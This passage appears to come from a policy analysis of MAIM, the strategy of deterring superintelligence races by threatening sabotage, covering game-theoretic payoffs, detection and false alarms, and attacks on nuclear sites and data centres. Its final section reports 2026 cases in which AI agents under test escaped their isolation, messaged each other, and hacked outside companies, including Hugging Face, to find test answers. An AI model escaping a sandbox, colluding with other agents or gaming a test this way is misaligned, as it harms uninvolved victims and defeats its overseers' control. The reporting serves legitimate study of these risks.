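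Without any punishment, sabotage would have to stop more than five in six projects to make racing a bad bet. A punishment has to be heavier if it might not be carried out. If the racer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that its rivals will carry it out, the punishment has to be greater than 40.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to stopping five in six. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage mostly causes delay, MAIM has to rely on threats against targets other than the AI project, which makes it deterrence by punishment and much more likely to escalate.

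The risk of war could be part of this punishment. The saboteur in the earlier example loses 3 by attacking and another 100 if a general war follows. It would also lose 100 if the racer won. If the racer has a 30 percent chance of winning, an attack that works half the time reduces the saboteur's expected loss by 15, so the saboteur will attack only if the risk of war is below 12 percent. The racer would also lose 100 in a war. Even if it were sure of being attacked, it would give up its project only if the risk of war were above 10 percent.

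| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Saboteur attacks if the risk of war is below | Racer gives up if the risk of war is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 10% |
| 75% | 19.5% | 2.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a conflict within the strategy. Quiet sabotage carries little risk of war, so a rival can credibly threaten it, but the racer may put up with it. A missile strike would be much more frightening, so the racer may not believe that anyone would order one. If sabotage works half the time, the rival is willing to attack and the racer is unwilling to continue only when the risk of war is between 10 and 12 percent. If it works a quarter of the time, no level of risk meets both conditions, and if it works three quarters of the time, a wide range does.

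Below the range, one state races and the other sabotages it anyway. If both states race and sabotage each other, the result resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's model. MIRI reports that this outcome has often occurred in tabletop exercises. Above the range, the threat of sabotage is a bluff. *Against racing to AGI*, which is sympathetic to deterrence because it would slow both sides down, warns about this end of the escalation ladder. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

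Racing may appeal less to an actual government than its expected value suggests. In the example, a racer that faces sabotage has an 85 percent chance of losing its investment. Cautious leaders might refuse that gamble even though it is favourable on average, and MIRI counts this in support of MAIM. MIRI adds that leaders afraid of losing the race might take risks they would normally avoid.

### Does the racer have anything to lose?

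In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. The three wrote that halting an AI programme has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack on it, because the state loses the programme either way. In the example, a state that races and is stopped by its rivals ends up only 5 worse off than if it had never tried, and it had some chance of winning 100.

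Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state that was determined to race. Its rivals would sabotage it in steps, making clear that they were willing to go further. The racer would have to divert money from research to protection. If it refused to negotiate or let anyone inspect its work, its rivals would have much better evidence of its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing and exposing a racer that the threat has failed to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in practice no state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. Whether that's true depends on how much the response would harm that state.

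They give a better answer when they suggest that states tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research. A state would then put most of its AI industry at risk only if it used those methods. If a successful attack also destroyed ordinary AI business worth 30, the racer in the example would expect to lose another 15, and racing would no longer be worthwhile. The RAND objection is therefore strong if rivals demand an end to all advanced AI work, but much weaker if they demand something narrower. A narrow demand is harder to police, though, because the same buildings and chips can be used for both permitted and prohibited work.

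Punishment may also come too late, because a state that has won a decisive advantage is well placed to ignore its rivals' threats. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement severely enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it. Unusually, the agreement would also include instructions for any future superintelligence on how to remedy the breach that created it. These instructions would deter only a racer that believed its own AI might follow them.

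### Sabotage without a signature

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that victims of AI-enabled attacks could tell who was responsible, since advanced AI could imitate the methods of another country's hackers. They also doubt that retaliation would be as reliable as it is with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither attribution nor reliable retaliation, because sabotage stops a project no matter who carried it out, and a state that expects to be sabotaged has less reason to start.

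Hendrycks and Khoja are right about denial. Anonymity even makes the threat more credible, because a victim that can't identify its attacker can't safely retaliate. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning that a racer has crossed a line and that worse will follow, and anonymous sabotage doesn't convey this. The victim might mistake it for a technical fault or blame the wrong country. Even if it suspected sabotage, it wouldn't know whose demands to meet. A saboteur could admit responsibility in private, but it would then risk retaliation.

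Wildeford and Delaney raise the more serious problem that the victim may deter the saboteur. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also cite similar American warnings, but as evidence that a threat can work without a precise red line. They observe that nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. If the threat of a nuclear response is why the grid is safe, the example supports MAIM by showing that vague threats can deter, but it also counts against MAIM because this threat deters attacks on infrastructure that American data centres depend on.

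Deterrence also depends on whether sabotage is seen as legitimate. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes might well change that much, but for deterrence to work, they would have to change before the race was nearly over, and the racer would have to be aware of the change.

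### When the prize is enormous

The calculations so far have assumed that the winner of the race gains about as much as a state would lose in a general war. Suppose instead that superintelligence is worth 1,000 to the winner and that the other state would lose 1,000, while each would still lose 100 in a war. If sabotage works half the time, the racer expects a net gain of 145 before counting the risk of war, and the saboteur expects to reduce its losses by 150. Both figures exceed the 100 that each would lose in a war, so the racer would go ahead and the saboteur would attack even if war were certain. If the value of the prize were unlimited, even the smallest chance of winning it would outweigh any finite punishment.

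This is the basis for the charge that MAIM, unlike MAD, has no stable equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither side could improve for itself by changing only its own choice. The charge is a little too broad, because Root's game does have an equilibrium in which both countries sabotage each other. But MAIM may lack one in which both hold back.

Another problem with assuming an unlimited prize is that it would justify starting a nuclear war for a one-in-a-million chance of success, and governments don't behave like that. IAPS points out that achieving dominance is not a priority for the American public, and that a world in which the United States and China both survived as great powers would satisfy most American objectives. China might care far more about keeping its sovereignty than the United States cares about taking it away. If the saboteur stands to lose 200 while the racer stands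 to gain only 100, the narrow range in the example widens to 10 to 27 percent.

That helps only if the racer seeks dominance. If two governments race because each fears the other, both have their survival at stake, and holding back looks dangerous to both. Suppose a state that holds back faces a 10 percent chance of losing 100 to a rival, and racing would remove this danger. The punishment needed to deter the state from racing then rises from 10 to 20.

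Leaders might also come to believe that winning the race to superintelligence would be bad for them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. A small threat would be enough to deter a government that thought the winner would probably lose control of its own AI.

### Does the threat make the race more dangerous?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research with near paranoia. Mazarr adds that MAIM gives a state pursuing superintelligence a reason to hurry, because a state that achieved it before being attacked could prevent the attack.

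Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Governments would spy on each other, misjudge what they saw and plan attacks even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. They argue that MAIM would at least add an agreed escalation ladder, talks about red lines, and inspections. This answers the worry about misjudgement well, but it is less convincing about haste, because a government that announces it will attack a project near completion gives the other side an extra reason to finish quickly and in secret.

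MIRI also argues that the case for inspections is circular. Proponents say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but states may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with each country's own spying and develop into shared verification. This avoids the circularity if the early spying is good enough for states to know when to act.

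For deterrence to work, a country racing to build superintelligence must also believe that it won't be sabotaged if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that intelligence agencies and military hackers spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, even when little is at stake. If a country slowed down and then found foreign malware in its data centres, it would have good reason to speed up again. IAPS thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If China instead sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, it would probably provoke escalation.

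This kind of bargain suits two leading AI powers better than Russia, which has no leading project to slow in return. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, without asking whether the rival could earn some trust. They admit that this would be hard, because penalties for breaking a promise may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and its leaders or their aims may change. But they argue that complete trust may be unnecessary. China might already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China, so a modest increase in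 trust could be enough to prevent an attack.

The effect of this kind of reassurance on MAIM depends on who offers it. If the racer reassures its rival, the rival has less reason to sabotage it, which weakens the threat meant to stop the race. If the potential saboteur reassures the racer, the racer has less reason to race.

### How likely is it to work?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

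Oscar Delaney, who wrote the earlier critique with Wildeford, has estimated the probability of each step in the argument for IAPS, assuming the United States is the country racing to superintelligence. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

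Those are one analyst's judgements, and they do not describe successful deterrence, because Delaney's second step requires attacks that actually cause a delay. That would include a slowdown that followed months of sabotage and a frightening crisis, but not one that China achieved by threat alone.

Delaney also writes that a government that wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places, so that rivals could destroy them with less loss of life. It would also refrain from giving its AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see inside and would not need missiles to stop them. *AI Security Priorities* recommends nearly the opposite for the United States, including credible commitments to respond to theft or sabotage with measures such as economic sanctions. A country that is ahead has obvious reasons to follow this advice instead, and the more effectively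 it does so, the less its rivals can rely on sabotage.

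## Could a rival see a dangerous project in time and stop it?

MAIM's second and third premises are that rivals can see a bid for superintelligence coming and disable it. To rely on them, a government has to know which activity counts as such a bid, learn of it early enough to respond, and do damage the other side can't quickly repair. No state is publicly known to have tried to stop an AI project this way. But over more than fifteen years, foreign governments have watched, sabotaged and bombed Iran's nuclear programme, and during the 2026 war with Iran both sides struck data centres.

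### Where could a state draw the line?

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is the easiest candidate to estimate from outside because it depends on chips and electricity, but it is only a loose guide to what the finished model can do. Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who wrote the AI Frontiers critique of MAIM, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. A compute limit based on American practice could easily have missed R1, while a limit low enough to account for such advances would cover many ordinary commercial projects.

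A tested capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, is closer to what a rival fears. However, only someone with access to the model can run the test, so the model's owner would learn the result first and could keep it secret. Hendrycks and colleagues also criticise proposals to halt development once models can hack or operate autonomously, because armed forces want those abilities and nobody would believe a promise to stop on reaching them.

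They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, as distinct from research that people do with AI's help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. That line would not affect most of the AI industry.

AI research doesn't become fully automated on a particular day, so it's hard to say at what level of automation a rival ought to act. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. A company could also keep a few people to approve whatever its AI systems proposed, and then deny, more or less truthfully, that its research was fully automated.

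Even developers have trouble locating such a line. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with far less information. A state could also advance in small steps, like Schelling's child wading out from the shore. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem".

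Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact lines. They observe that courts enforce "reasonable" behaviour without defining it in advance, while tax law, which tries to specify everything, is particularly fragile. They have a point, because a state that threatened to attack any training run above a certain size would give its rival a reason to stay just below that size or split the work into two runs.

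The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, though, because a court is a third party whose rulings both sides have to accept. Here the state that makes the threat would also decide whether its rival had crossed the line. A rival that can't tell where the line is may doubt that stopping would keep it safe, and without that assurance it has less reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can't be arbitrarily vague, so they reject "AGI" as a threshold. They want states to start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

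A government could instead be exact about the forbidden activity and vague about its response. Its rival would know what to avoid, and the government would not have committed itself to a missile strike over a minor breach. But even when an activity can be measured, a rival's intentions may remain unclear. Uranium is suitable for weapons at about 90 percent enrichment, and by May 2025 Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms at 60 percent, at sites that inspectors visited. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that when Israel and the United States attacked that June, neither presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Measurements of uranium could show how close Iran was to a weapon, but not whether it intended to build one. AI research involves the same uncertainty about intentions and has no measure as good as enrichment.

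### What satellites and spies could find out

A satellite can spot a large data centre during construction. The size of its power supply and cooling equipment limits how many chips can run there, so analysts can roughly estimate its maximum computing power, but they can't tell what it is being used for. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a company could move chips from answering customers' questions to running AI systems that do research without building anything new, and its electricity use might barely change.

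Scientists' activities can reveal more about a secret project than its buildings do. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise suggest that states gather information about the professional activities of a rival's AI scientists. This method becomes less useful as AI takes over the research, because spies have fewer people to follow or recruit.

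The best evidence of a dangerous project is in the developer's own plans and internal measurements. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster, so a foreign government would have to steal that evidence to see it.

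Spying could also make a race worse, because information that would warn a rival about a dangerous project would often help the rival build its own. Arnold thinks monitoring a competitor's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing the secrets behind it, and a company that discovers an intruder cannot know which the intruder came to do. During the Cold War, the two superpowers tolerated some espionage because each wanted the other to know that it could retaliate. A state close to superintelligence would have more reason to hide its progress, and might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is.

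The United States and China would not be equally able to monitor each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think that hacking into employees' messages would be enough to spy on most AI projects, but Arnold expects the United States to find it much harder to get inside Chinese companies, which have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to examine, but this shows only what they have finished. Both governments would also have to follow many laboratories at once, some with several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States alone that are developing frontier models.

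Poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, but it is a particular problem for MAIM, because a country that plans to sabotage only dangerous projects has to know how far its rival has got. A country that prepares to withstand whatever its rival builds can tolerate being wrong about this. Agreed inspections might help, but until they exist each side has to rely on its own intelligence.

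### Why most alarms could be false

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 large AI projects, 20 (2 percent) are dangerous. Analysts flag 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 5 percent of the harmless ones. They therefore catch 18 dangerous projects, miss two, and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Although the analysts classify about 95 percent of all projects correctly, only 18 of the 67 projects they flag, or 27 percent, are dangerous.

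In the first example of a preventive attack, attacking was worthwhile if the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage was above 26 percent. If a dangerous project is one that would bring such an advantage unless stopped, the government should attack a flagged project, because the chance that it is dangerous is 27 percent. Nearly three times out of four, the government would be attacking a harmless project. If the analysts flagged 6 percent of harmless projects instead of 5, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous would fall to 23 percent and the government should wait. No agency could measure its error rate that precisely for a kind of project that has never existed.

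The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few changes to the example show.

| Assumptions, for 1,000 projects | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| Only 1% of harmless projects flagged | 18 | about 10 | 65% | 2 |
| 10% of projects are dangerous | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
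| Secrecy halves the detection rate | 9 | 49 | 16% | 11 |

The third case matters because dangerous projects would presumably become more common as the technology advanced, so the same intelligence report would deserve more belief then than it does today. Two governments could also read identical evidence and reach opposite conclusions if one thought superintelligence was near and the other thought today's methods would never produce it.

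Secrecy hurts both sides in the last case. It hides more than half of the dangerous projects and makes each alarm less reliable, so an attack is more likely to hit a harmless project.

A second source of evidence would greatly reduce false alarms. If analysts checked every flagged project again, using equally accurate but fully independent evidence, 87 percent of the projects flagged both times would be dangerous. However, they would miss about four dangerous projects instead of two. Independent evidence is hard to find. A photograph of a new data centre and a contract for its electricity both confirm only that somebody is building a large data centre, so they are not two separate signs of danger. The second check would also take time.

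### How much time would there be?

Estimates of how quickly automated research could lead to superintelligence differ widely. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that the move to superintelligence might take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time for rivals to intervene.

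A government would use up some of that time before it could act. If its analysts took two months to detect and confirm a project, and its leaders took another month to decide, it would be ready to act after three months. That would be soon enough to interrupt a process that took a year, but not one that took two months. If research were running at ten times the normal speed, those three months would also bring as much progress as two and a half ordinary years, so the project it attacked would be very different from the one its analysts had described.

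A rival needs to know when a state would gain a decisive lead, which none of these estimates quite measures. A state might gain that lead before it reached superintelligence, if a weaker system could disable its enemies' defences, or much later, if it still had to build weapons and train people to use them. In the second case, factories and military exercises would give further warning, but by then an attack on the AI project would accomplish little.

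The evidence from 2026 gives modest support to the slower estimates. METR found a doubling of speed at Anthropic, which is far short of an explosion and happened while people were still directing most of the work. On Anthropic's own figures, Claude went in six months from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it. If the remaining three quarters took roughly as long, rivals would have months of gradual warning before research was fully automated. But these figures describe a partly automated process, and the fast estimates are about what happens once people no longer limit the pace.

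Abecassis concludes that fully automated research would be useless as a red line if it led to superintelligence within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states with good enough information about each other's projects could agree on earlier lines, with wider safety margins. Earlier lines would give states more time to act but would cause more false alarms, because they have to cover projects that might become dangerous, most of which never will.

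Arnold thinks a frightened government with only partial information will have to choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking at once. Its decision should depend partly on how much an attack would achieve.

### How long would a project stay stopped?

An attack that destroys computing power delays a project by roughly

share of computing lost × time needed to replace it

If a project loses half its chips and takes six months to replace them, it does only three months' worth of work in that time and finishes three months late. If it had spread its chips evenly over five sites and lost only one site, the delay would be about five weeks. In his estimate for IAPS, Oscar Delaney assumed that Chinese attacks would have to delay American development by at least six months. A project would be delayed that long if, for example, it lost half its chips and took a full year to replace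 them.

The formula applies only if the surviving chips can continue the work. A large training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication, so damage to part of a site might stop it altogether until developers rearranged the work. Automated research would probably be harder to disrupt, because many copies of an AI can work on separate problems in separate places. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to move training to other facilities after an attack and rebuild what they lost. They also note that AI development depends less and less on any central location.

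Hidden sabotage works differently because it destroys no hardware. If somebody corrupts a training run and the developers notice after six weeks, they lose about six weeks plus the time it takes to find the cause, provided they kept an earlier copy of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such sabotage would be hard to recognise, since training is unpredictable even without interference. Developers who suspected it might lose more time checking sound results than they lost to the sabotage itself.

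Hendrycks and colleagues also count stealing a model's weights as a form of covert sabotage. Theft doesn't slow the leading project, but it narrows the lead, which may be enough for a state that fears domination. It doesn't help a state that fears a loss of control, because two projects might then lose control of the same model.

A determined racer could try to protect its computers by building its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues say this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, though they give no source for the figure. If an ordinary data centre took two years, an underground one would take six to ten. They also expect it to cost several hundred billion dollars in total and to make adding chips later very difficult. Spies, hackers and disloyal employees could still get at the project, and a rival could sabotage it during the long construction.

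These obstacles seem serious for a whole frontier project, at least while developers need new buildings every year. They matter much less for the model's weights, since the racer could keep copies in an existing bunker. After a successful attack, the racer would be short of computing power but would still have its best model and the people who built it.

The attacker's best chance of a long delay is probably to prevent the racer from replacing its chips. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the supply chain for the most advanced AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. If a project lost half its chips and had to wait two years for new ones, it would fall a year behind. But the chips come largely from Taiwan, and a blockade would hurt the world economy, including the attacker's.

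### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of nuclear weapons, and only the inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much it had done.

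Stuxnet had a smaller effect on Iran. The malicious software probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them within months, and outside estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. In April 2021 an explosion, which most observers blamed on Israel, destroyed the power supply at Natanz and damaged thousands more centrifuges. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent for the first time, and it restricted access for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

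The attacks of June 2025 were far heavier. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, and the United States then used the largest conventional bomb in its arsenal against the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. Davenport collects officials' estimates from the following weeks of how far the attacks had set Iran back. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "maybe a few months" in a classified assessment, the Pentagon one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission "many years". These officials were judging damage to a few known sites that their countries had studied for decades. A government that had just attacked an AI project would find it at least as hard to tell whether it needed to attack again.

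US intelligence later settled on a figure in between. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported in May 2026 that, before the attacks, American analysts had thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it decided to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the bombing added about six months. Almost a year later the estimate was the same, so Iran had apparently not recovered any of that time. That is a better result for the attackers than "six months" suggests. President Trump started a second war on 28 February 2026, partly to prevent an Iranian bomb, but it had not lengthened the estimate. Most of the American strikes in that war were against conventional forces.

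The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran's parliament passed a law against cooperating with the IAEA, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unknown in November 2026. That uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

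Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started before they could. According to a confidential IAEA report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

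Enriched uranium and AI model weights both take an enormous industrial effort to produce, but are then small enough to hide. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by Ynet, thinks Iran's uranium is probably in underground sites that American bombs can't reach. Model weights would be even harder to destroy, because copies can be kept in many places at once.

The nuclear record also shows that an attacker can target processing plants and scientists. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the missing uranium hardly mattered, because the strikes had destroyed the plant that Iran would need to turn it into metal for a bomb. For AI, the equivalent target would be the supply of chips. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, believes that killing scientists made an Iranian bomb less certain to work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed,"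 he said. Know-how may be harder to destroy in AI research as machines take over the work, because it would also be in the models' weights.

In each of these cases the attackers gained some time, but the target became more secretive or more ambitious, except perhaps after Stuxnet. The delays were still useful to the attackers. Iraq never got its bomb, because another war intervened, and Iran did not have one in late 2026. But a nuclear programme takes years or decades, and none of these targets could strike back with nuclear weapons. A six-month delay would matter more in AI, where half a year can separate one generation of models from the next, and the secrecy that followed would do more damage, because outsiders can already see so little.

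### Data centres under fire in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that AWS had confirmed direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a site in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones into which AWS divides its Emirati data centres. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

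Both sides then carried out more attacks. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* also lists another drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April, and an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, which only Iranian state media reported. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. AWS's public status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

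The strikes did lasting damage to the buildings. Cloud companies normally keep copies of data in several zones, assuming that only one will fail at a time. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages in services such as banking and payments. In September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and the company announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones.

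The damage to the work was much smaller. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer would presumably be at least as careful with its weights as a bank is with its accounts. The war therefore supports both sides of the argument about MAIM. A few drones, far cheaper than the missiles strategists usually have in mind, closed large data centres for more than half a year, but most customers kept operating from other regions.

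None of the reported attacks was an attempt to stop a rival from building advanced AI. The Revolutionary Guard said it carried out the March strikes because Amazon supports the American military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that AWS hosts Maven, a US military system, and that attacking a data centre can make strategic sense if armed forces use it. The closest case was a US-Israeli strike, reported in Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*, on a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported Iranian work on AI. But Iran was nowhere near superintelligence, and the strike was one of many in a war that had already started.

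Even so, the war weakens the objection that governments regard bombing a data centre as an outrage. Both sides in a major war have now done it, and RUSI expects other states to follow Iran's example. Attacking a data centre on the territory of a nuclear power in peacetime would still be a much bigger step.

Amazon's customers could recover because its other regions had spare capacity. But computing capacity is scarce, and a project to build superintelligence might already be using a large share of its country's best chips. It would then have little spare capacity to move to, unless its government took over chips that were serving ordinary customers. To prevent such a takeover, a rival would have to attack commercial data centres all over the country, which would look much more like the start of a war than sabotage of one project.

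## How could a crisis over AI start, and how could it grow?

A crisis over AI could begin before any government decides to attack. In 2026, models from four American companies broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. None of these break-ins caused an international crisis, but similar ones at a Chinese AI company or on a military network might have, because it took days or months to find out what had happened.

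### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on very hard hacking problems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tried to keep the agents offline and separate from each other, but the agents got onto the internet and left each other messages on an internal server. On 11 July they used previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face and look for answers to the test. By the next day they controlled machines in several of its computer clusters.

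Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company used its own AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but it could not tell which model was behind the attack. It named no culprit and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

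On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity in its own network. Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Finding out who was responsible had therefore taken nine days, even though Hugging Face was expert in AI and OpenAI was willing to admit responsibility. OpenAI had had earlier clues. One of its teams noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of that activity.

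The other companies took longer. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and on 24 July identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Another worked out that its target was real and stopped. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

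Meta admitted on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributed this to a configuration error. Meta was still investigating when Fortune (2026) asked about it. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by the contractor Irregular (Willison, 2026). Google did not confirm this until September.

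In another case, a government was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions. A victim could have correctly traced these actions to the British government but wrongly concluded that an official had ordered them.

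### What a foreign government could have concluded

Suppose OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese AI company's servers during a standoff over Taiwan. Chinese analysts would have found an intruder that used unknown software flaws, a method long associated with well-funded state hackers, to steal passwords and search for data used to test AI models. They could reasonably have taken this for espionage, the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder. The agents got in each other's way and were looking only for the answers to a test, which would have seemed odd, but a suspicious analyst could have dismissed this behavior as a disguise.

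If Chinese officials had called Washington on 14 July, American officials could honestly have denied any involvement, since OpenAI did not yet know about it either. OpenAI's announcement a week later would have made the denial look like a lie.

Beijing might also have acted before asking, by sending its own hackers into American AI companies to look for the culprit and prepare to shut down the companies' systems. The Americans, who did not know about the first break-in, would have discovered the second and considered it unprovoked, so each government would have had good evidence that the other had acted first.

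Blaming a private company might not have calmed Beijing, because Chinese strategists already see American commercial technology as something that could quickly become military. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) describes how they worry that Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network, can decide whether a country at war gets its services.

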